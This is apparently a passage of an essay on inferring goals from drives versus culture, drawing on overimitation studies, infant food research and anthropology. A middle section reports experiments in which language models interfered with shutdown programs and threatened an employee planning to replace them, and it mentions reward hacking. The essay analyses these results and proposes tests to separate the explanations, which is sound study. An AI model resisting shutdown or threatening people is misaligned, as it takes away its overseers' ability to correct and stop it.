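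The neuroscience is uncertain too, since some researchers deny that emotions correspond to separate inherited systems. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2018), Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron called for systematic replication of the findings about human values that AI designers might rely on.

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison started from culture instead. They imagined a robot that has to fetch a prescription drug. If its designer rewards it only for getting the drug quickly, it may take the drug and leave without paying. Riedl and Harrison have people write simple stories about how such an errand normally goes. A program combines the stories into a map of the usual events and their order, and the robot earns rewards for following it. The robot then learns to wait in the queue and pay.

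The robot in this example learns from stories how to get the drug, but its designer has already given it the goal of getting it. Sarma and Hay's approach would help more with inferring goals, because a machine that knew about pain could work out why a sick person wanted medicine, though it would not learn from this that people queue.

Learning from stories is difficult because writers leave out what everyone knows, and many stories are about people who behave badly. Asking people to describe ordinary errands reduces the problem of bad behaviour, but the robot then learns only about errands that somebody has described. It also learns what people do but not necessarily why, which Hutto thought was the main thing people learn from stories. The robot could earn its reward for queueing without any idea of what the other customers believed or wanted.

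### What language models can know about hunger

Language models have learned from far more stories than Riedl and Harrison could collect. They have no body whose water or energy they must keep near a set point. The computers that run them need electricity, but a model doesn't ordinarily develop a drive to get more when the supply runs low. It can still predict that someone who has eaten salted crisps will want water, because people have often written about being thirsty after eating salt.

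This apparent counterexample to the claim that one must have felt a drive to recognise it in others is inconclusive, because the people who wrote the text had felt thirst, and the model may be relying on what they learned by introspection. A network like ToMnet that had learned only from records of what animals ate, drank and did would be a cleaner test, because nobody would have described thirst to it.

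A language model also can't use Moore's method in its original form, because it has no bodily needs of its own to draw on. This also means it can't project its own thirst onto someone else. But it has learned about hunger together with fasting, dieting, table manners and hunger strikes, and an experimenter can't easily remove that knowledge, even by asking questions that don't mention culture. The model's success would therefore not show that an observer can infer goals without cultural information.

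Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that digitally simulated agents have no motivation of their own. On his account, living things use the physical fluctuations inside them to generate action, and their structure directs it, much as the arrangement of logs directs a fire. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to calculate accurately. It can store knowledge, but it lacks the internal source of movement that Kiefer thinks desire requires. If he is right, Yoshida and Man's agents don't want food, even though they act to get it.

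Kiefer thinks this lack of motivation helps explain reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Reward hacking is weak evidence for his view, because living animals do something similar when they work for calorie-free saccharin.

His argument depends more on whether a drive must come from a particular kind of physical process. If thirst is any state with the right causes and effects, Reachy has something like a simple thirst. If a drive must arise from a bodily need, the answer depends on whether a falling number in a program can count as such a need.

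### Self-preservation as a means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro used "drive" differently, to mean a tendency that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless their designers counteracted it. He argued that such systems, even with very different goals, would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. A machine built only to play chess might resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

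These tendencies are means to other goals, whereas hunger can make an animal eat even when eating serves no further plan. If the chess machine's only goal were that games be won, it would have no reason to resist being replaced by a machine that would win more of them. Its desire for resources need not have a set point either, since more computing power might always help.

An observer can also infer less about an agent's goals from Omohundro's drives than from hunger. The observer can expect a hungry animal to look for food, but learns little about what a machine ultimately wants from seeing it acquire money or avoid being switched off, because either would help with almost any goal.

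In 2025 and 2026, researchers disputed whether language models showed a drive for self-preservation. In some experiments, models interfered with a program that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks. In others, set in fictional companies, models threatened an employee who planned to replace them. Some researchers thought the models might be trying to preserve themselves. Others argued that the models were trying to follow their instructions, which told them to complete a task but did not make it clear that allowing a shutdown took priority. The models might also have been imitating the many fictional machines that refuse to be switched off.

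These explanations make different predictions.

| Why the model interferes | When it should interfere |
|---|---|
| It wants to keep running for its own sake | Even when it has no task left |
| It needs to keep running to complete a task | When shutdown would prevent the task from being completed |
| It thinks its instructions put the task first | When the instructions don't clearly give shutdown priority |
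| It is imitating stories about machines | More often when the situation resembles such a story |

Clearer instructions reduced interference with shutdown and stopped it in some models, which suggests that ambiguity had caused much of it. The models could still have a weak tendency towards self-preservation that clear instructions override, just as a hungry person may leave a cake alone when asked. Interference that continues after a clear instruction doesn't prove that a model wants to survive either, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions unrelated to shutdown.

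Experimenters can learn more by changing one condition at a time. They could tell a model that its task is finished, that another system will complete it, or that the shutdown will last only a minute, and see which of these changes its behavior. Some researchers also want to examine what happens inside the models, since two models with different aims might behave identically in ordinary tests.

In this debate, "drive" usually means a stable tendency to seek some outcome. To show that a model had something closer to thirst, researchers would have to find an internal state that grew when the model was deprived of something and subsided when the model got it. They could then vary the deprivation, as Miller proposed for rats.

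## Evidence on actions that no drive explains

An observer who explains behaviour only by drives can find an explanation for almost any action, because some bodily state will always fit it better than the others, so his mistakes are hard to notice. A calculation with invented numbers shows how he could misread the woman who pushes away her colleague's plate.

### The refused meal in numbers

Suppose she has eaten nothing for a day. The observer thinks she is probably hungry, but she might be ill, or still full from an enormous meal the day before. He gives each state a starting probability and multiplies it by the chance that someone in that state would refuse food. He then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.1725.

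| State | Probability before the refusal | Chance of refusing | Product | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0425 | 25% |
| Ill | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 52% |
| Sated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 23% |

He concludes that she is more likely to be ill than anything else. His estimates are reasonable and his arithmetic is correct, but she is fasting, and he hasn't considered that. Suppose he moves 0.10 of the probability from "hungry" to "keeping a fast", and assumes that someone keeping a fast refuses food 98 per cent of the time. The products then add up to 0.2655.

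| State | Probability before the refusal | Chance of refusing | Product | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, not fasting | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 14% |
| Keeping a fast | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.0980 | 37% |
| Ill | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 34% |
| Sated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 15% |

Fasting is now the most likely explanation, though only just. If he knew that most people in the town fast at this time of year, he might move 0.60 instead of 0.10, and the probability of fasting would be 80 per cent. So he needs to know something about local customs both to think of fasting and to judge how likely it is.

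More refusals would not have corrected the observer's first list. If she turned down three plates, and each refusal were independent given her state, he would become 74 per cent sure that she was ill. Other evidence would help more. If a doctor ruled out illness after the first refusal, he would think it about equally likely that she was hungry but refusing good food or that she was still full after a day without eating. Neither is a good explanation, so he might suspect that his list was incomplete, but he still wouldn't know what to add.

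### When the movement seems to be the goal

Adults often offer another explanation when no ordinary goal fits an action. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed 128 Americans an animated character, Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, then jumped again and slid to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said he intended to do this.

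The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty of them said that Tim intended to make the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide". Another 33 imagined a goal outside the movement, such as reaching something overhead. Seven thought he was dancing, three that he was exercising, and one that he was performing a ritual. These participants presumably knew what rituals were, so a repeated sequence of movements in an empty space does not seem to be enough to bring one to mind.

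To test whether people describe the movements only because they have nothing better to say, Schachner and Carey also asked in a second experiment what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. No one answered that it was the movements, and most said they didn't know or that he had no secret. The researchers also showed some participants Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of these 30 people said that he intended the movements, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself and judged that he meant to.

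Schachner and Carey explain these answers with Bayesian reasoning. Any movement would fit the idea that someone "meant to move like that", so the idea predicts very little. They compare the problem to guessing whether a computer prints only even numbers or only powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two is the better guess. There are 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 and only six powers of two, so the powers rule makes this output about 69 times as probable. Similarly, an observer should prefer "he is sorting balls" whenever it fits, and conclude that the movement was the goal only when nothing more specific does.

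A third experiment tested this by giving Tim a star to carry and putting a box with a star on it at the other side of the screen. When he jumped towards the box and stopped, nobody said jumping was his goal. When he jumped towards it and then away, a third of the participants said so. Adding more jumps back and forth did not reliably raise that proportion, so repetition alone doesn't explain the answers.

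An observer who reached this conclusion about the woman would say that she refuses food because she means to refuse it. In the first experiment, 84 per cent of the people who thought Tim's movements were his goal expected the same pattern to continue, while those who had imagined some other goal were at chance. The observer would similarly expect the woman to refuse the next plate, but he would have no reason to expect her to eat after sunset, because he has only redescribed what he saw.

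### Copying steps that do nothing

Children face the same problem when they watch an adult do something that seems pointless, and they often copy it. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first observed this with a transparent box that contained a reward. An adult performed several actions that plainly had no effect on the reward, then took it out. Chimpanzees left out the useless actions, but children in British nursery schools repeated them. Psychologists call this overimitation. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

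According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, chimpanzees who can't see how the box works copy such actions about as much as children do. When they can see how it works, they leave out the useless steps. An observer who thought only about the adult's desire for the reward would also leave them out, because that desire explains why the adult opened the door but not why he first tapped the side of the box.

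Some researchers have called overimitation a universal human trait, but the evidence from small-scale societies conflicts. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, found that children from remote Bushman communities in southern Africa copied much like children from a large industrialised city. The child's age and familiarity with the adult made no difference. Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, in *Where Culture Takes Hold*, extended the work to Aboriginal Australian children and again found little difference between the groups.

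*Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) reports a different result from the Central African Republic. The Aka are hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu are neighboring farmers who trade with them. Berl and Hewlett put a piece of bubble gum in a transparent box. A man from the participant's own community tapped the box on the right and then the left, slid open a door on top, and poked a barrier beneath it, none of which helped. He then slid open the front door and took out the gum. After three demonstrations, he said "Your turn".

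The table shows how many of the people who got the gum skipped all four useless steps. The British figures come from earlier studies with similar boxes.

| Group | Skipped every useless step |
|---|---|
| Aka children, aged 4 to 7 | 60% |
| Ngandu children, aged 4 to 7 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 11% |
| British children, aged about 3½ and 5 | 0% |

These percentages come from only 15 Aka children, 13 Ngandu children and about ten adults, and they leave out children who saw the demonstration but never got the gum. When Berl and Hewlett counted useless actions, the two groups of children did not differ significantly, although Aka children performed fewer than Aka adults. The study is reason to doubt that all children copy as readily as British children, but it can't show how large the difference is.

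Berl and Hewlett suggest that the Bushman and Aboriginal communities in the earlier studies had changed through long contact with Western society. The Aka have had less such contact. They value equality and personal autonomy, while the Ngandu go to school and emphasise respect for elders. Aka children may also be used to objects whose workings they can see. Berl and Hewlett did not test these explanations, and Aka adults, who share the children's values, copied at least as much as the Ngandu children.

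### Why children copy them

Children may copy useless steps because they think the steps are necessary, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the causal confusion account. Schachner and Carey propose instead that the child has correctly inferred a goal. If an adult deliberately makes taps that don't help him get the gum, perhaps he wants to make the taps as well as get the gum, and a child who copies his goals will then copy the taps.

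Several experiments fit this proposal. When an adult grasps one of her own ears, children grasp the ear on the same side but often use the other arm. When she grasps the air beside her ear, they copy the movement more exactly. Infants who see someone make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house often just put the mouse in the house. If there is no house, they are more likely to make it hop.

Cristine Legare and Harvey Whitehouse have suggested that when an action leaves everything as it was, people take that as a cue that it is a ritual. In 2011 they reported that children copied an adult more exactly when she moved an object and put it back than when she moved it somewhere new. Schachner and Carey point out that moving an object and putting it back is also an inefficient way to achieve anything, so the children could have been responding to the inefficiency.

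In the experiment with the star, Tim sometimes ended where he began and sometimes ended nearer the box after going back and forth. When he ended where he began, 23 of 60 people said that the movement was his goal, and when he ended nearer the box, 22 of 60 did. So for adults at least, returning to the starting point made no difference. But these adults were naming a goal, not copying an action, so this cue could still affect how closely children copy.

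Whatever its cause, copying of this kind lets people learn customs without understanding them. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes the theory that it helps children acquire conventions and rituals, which they could hardly discover by trial and error. A girl who skips lunch because her older sister does has learned to keep a fast before she knows what it is for. An observer who doesn't know the purpose either might not learn it by asking her.

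### Food preferences and social groups

Infants use at least one kind of social information to predict what people will eat. In *Early emerging system for reasoning about the social nature of food* (Liberman, Woodward and colleagues, 2016), infants watched a video in which one person ate from a bowl and said she liked the food. A second person then tried food from either the same bowl or another one, and disliked it. If the infants expected the two people to agree, they should have looked longer at the disagreement; otherwise, they should have looked longer at the second bowl, which nobody had touched before.

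Each row of the table gives the average looking times of 16 infants.

| What the infants knew about the two people | Age of infants | They disagreed about a food | The second person disliked a new food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 months | 8.3 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| They had greeted each other warmly | 14 months | 7.6 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| They had turned away from each other | 14 months | 8.1 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
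| Both spoke English | 11 months | 6.2 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Both spoke Spanish | 11 months | 6.3 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| One spoke English and one Spanish | 11 months | 4.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| One spoke English and one Spanish (infants from multilingual homes) | 11 months | 7.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The infants seem to have expected people to like the same food unless those people were unfriendly to each other or spoke different languages. The language difference mattered only to infants who heard one language at home. Infants did not expect people to agree about empty bowls, even people who had greeted each other warmly.

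The results differed for disgust. Two people turned away from each other, and one of them then tried a food and disliked it. Infants looked longer when the other person liked that food (10.1 seconds) than when she liked a new one (7.4 seconds), so they apparently expected even people who were unfriendly to each other to share a dislike. Liberman and colleagues suggest that this expectation could help infants avoid dangerous food.

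A food that poisons one person will probably poison another, whatever language either speaks. An observer who knew only about bodies could therefore predict that disgust would be widely shared, but would have no reason to expect tastes to differ between groups. Infants expect both before they can follow a story. They also infer social relationships from shared tastes. *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships* cites research in which nine-month-olds expected people who liked the same food to be friendly.

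Sixteen infants is a small group, but similar results in several groups make chance a less likely explanation. None of the videos showed a hungry person refusing to eat. If infants interpreted such a refusal as disgust, they might expect everyone else to refuse the food too. They would then be wrong about the fasting woman, like the observer who thinks she is ill.

### A wink and a twitch

In "Thick Description" (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink badly to make fun of it, and may practise in front of a mirror. A camera would record nearly the same movement each time. Geertz thought an anthropologist's task was to tell these actions apart, which requires knowing the shared code that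 makes closing an eyelid a signal.

An observer who didn't know the code could partly interpret the boys' eye movements by watching for longer. Twitches should happen even when a boy is alone, while winks should happen mostly when the friend is looking. If the friend reliably hid a ball after a wink, the observer could infer that the wink was a signal to hide it. The parody would be harder to interpret, because the observer would have to recognise that the third boy was copying a wink and did not want anyone to hide anything. Other boys' laughter might help the observer recognise this.

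*Motor representation in goal ascription* gives a similar example, in which Lucina waves her arms in the street. She could be hailing a taxi, attracting someone's attention or exercising. The paper argues that observers can learn the goals of some actions by representing the movements in their own motor systems, without first knowing anything about the other person's mind. This may work well for reaching and grasping, but an observer from a place without taxis could represent every movement of Lucina's arms and still not discover that she wanted a taxi.

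Fieldwork gives an anthropologist information she couldn't get from watching a single meal. She can ask a fasting woman why she isn't eating, listen to what the woman's neighbours say about people who break the fast, and learn that the sick and travellers may eat. The anthropologist can then predict that the woman will accept food if she falls ill or goes on a long journey, even without having seen this happen.

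Miller's argument for thirst applies here too. The month, the time of day, illness and travel all affect whether the woman accepts food, water and cigarettes, so it is simpler to assume one state, keeping the fast, than to link each circumstance to each refusal. A patient observer could infer this state from records alone, but he could not learn from them that she believes God requires the fast, which might be her own explanation. MacIntyre thought an observer needed this kind of setting to identify an intention.

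### How much intentions count

An anthropologist also has to find out how much people in a society care about intentions. H. Clark Barrett, who had earlier found that the Shuar could recognise chasing and fighting from moving arrowheads, investigated this with Bolyanatz and other colleagues in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). They told stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them traditional and small-scale. The other two were Los Angeles and a rural community called Storozhnitsa.

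In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it by accident, and in others he did it on purpose. In another set of stories, the researchers left out his intention and gave him a motive to do it or a motive not to. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether he should be punished, and what it would do to his reputation.

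Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point more severe on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was intentional or motivated. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food taboo, which was not quite statistically significant. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba or the people of Yasawa.

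The study measured how much intentions affected moral judgements, so it doesn't show that people in Yasawa can't tell what others intend. Even there, people judged hitting someone less harshly if it was in self-defence or to reach a bucket of water to put out a fire. Other researchers have reported that some Pacific societies discourage speculation about why people act as they do. Someone could understand an intention but consider it rude or irrelevant to mention it.

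If people blame someone almost as much for breaking a food taboo by accident as on purpose, she has good reason to refuse a dish whenever she isn't sure what is in it. An observer who knew that she was hungry and had eaten similar dishes before, but not about the taboo, would have difficulty explaining her refusal and might conclude that she disliked the cook.

### Whether customs serve a drive to belong

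Someone who explains every action by drives could reply that customs serve social drives, and that people fast, wink and tap boxes because they want acceptance or status. Macmillan lists acceptance and approval among the social drives, so this reply doesn't require an unusual theory of motivation. It also fits some of the evidence, such as Berl and Hewlett's note that Western participants copy useless steps less when the demonstrator is their own age or younger. One would expect this if copying is partly deference to people with more status.

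We can test this reply by asking what it would let an observer predict. Suppose he knows that the woman wants to belong but knows nothing about her group. He can think of 20 food customs she might follow, such as avoiding pork, avoiding beef or not eating by day, and considers them equally common. Her wish to belong makes it likely that she follows her group's customs, but it fits all 20 equally well. If her group has just one of them, he should give each a probability of 5 per cent. If he then sees five of her friends refuse food until sunset, he can predict that she will do the same, but he learned which custom it was from watching her friends.

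Schachner and Carey's reasoning about movements applies here. A wish to belong could explain nearly any custom, so seeing someone follow a particular custom is little evidence for it. The explanation is more informative if the observer also knows what the group does, because it then makes some predictions that "people here don't eat by day" does not. If belonging works like thirst, leaving the woman out of her group for a while should make her follow its customs more closely, and welcoming her back should reduce the effect. She should also keep the fast less strictly when nobody can find out.

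Status has a similar limitation. Berl and Hewlett originally trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate the box to the Aka, who show respect to the more influential Ngandu. Many of the Aka children, particularly girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. Deference is also compatible with copying him especially carefully to please him, so an observer would have to know how the Aka show deference to predict which response would occur.

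Adults' behavior is also hard to explain as learning. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless actions even more faithfully than preschoolers do, although their reason for doing so is less clear. A wish to conform could explain the copying, but not why the action was a tap on the left side of a box rather than the right.

The hunger striker is even harder to explain by a drive to belong, because she refuses food that everyone around her is eating. She may want to belong to a political movement whose members admire her sacrifice, but the observer would have to know about the movement before he could predict the strike. If he chose the group only after seeing what she did, he could explain her eating lunch just as easily, by saying that she wanted her colleagues to accept her.

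Customs might also help people to belong without anyone intending it. Nielsen and Tomaselli argue that overimitation is an evolutionary adaptation essential to passing on culture. If so, the function of copying may be to transmit culture, just as the function of eating is nutrition, but the child who taps the box wants only to do it properly. A fast could likewise strengthen a woman's ties to her neighbours even if her own goal is to obey God. An observer could use MacIntyre's test to tell these goals apart. If she still refused lunch during Ramadan after moving to a town where nobody fasted or cared whether she did, belonging to the people around her would probably not be her main reason.
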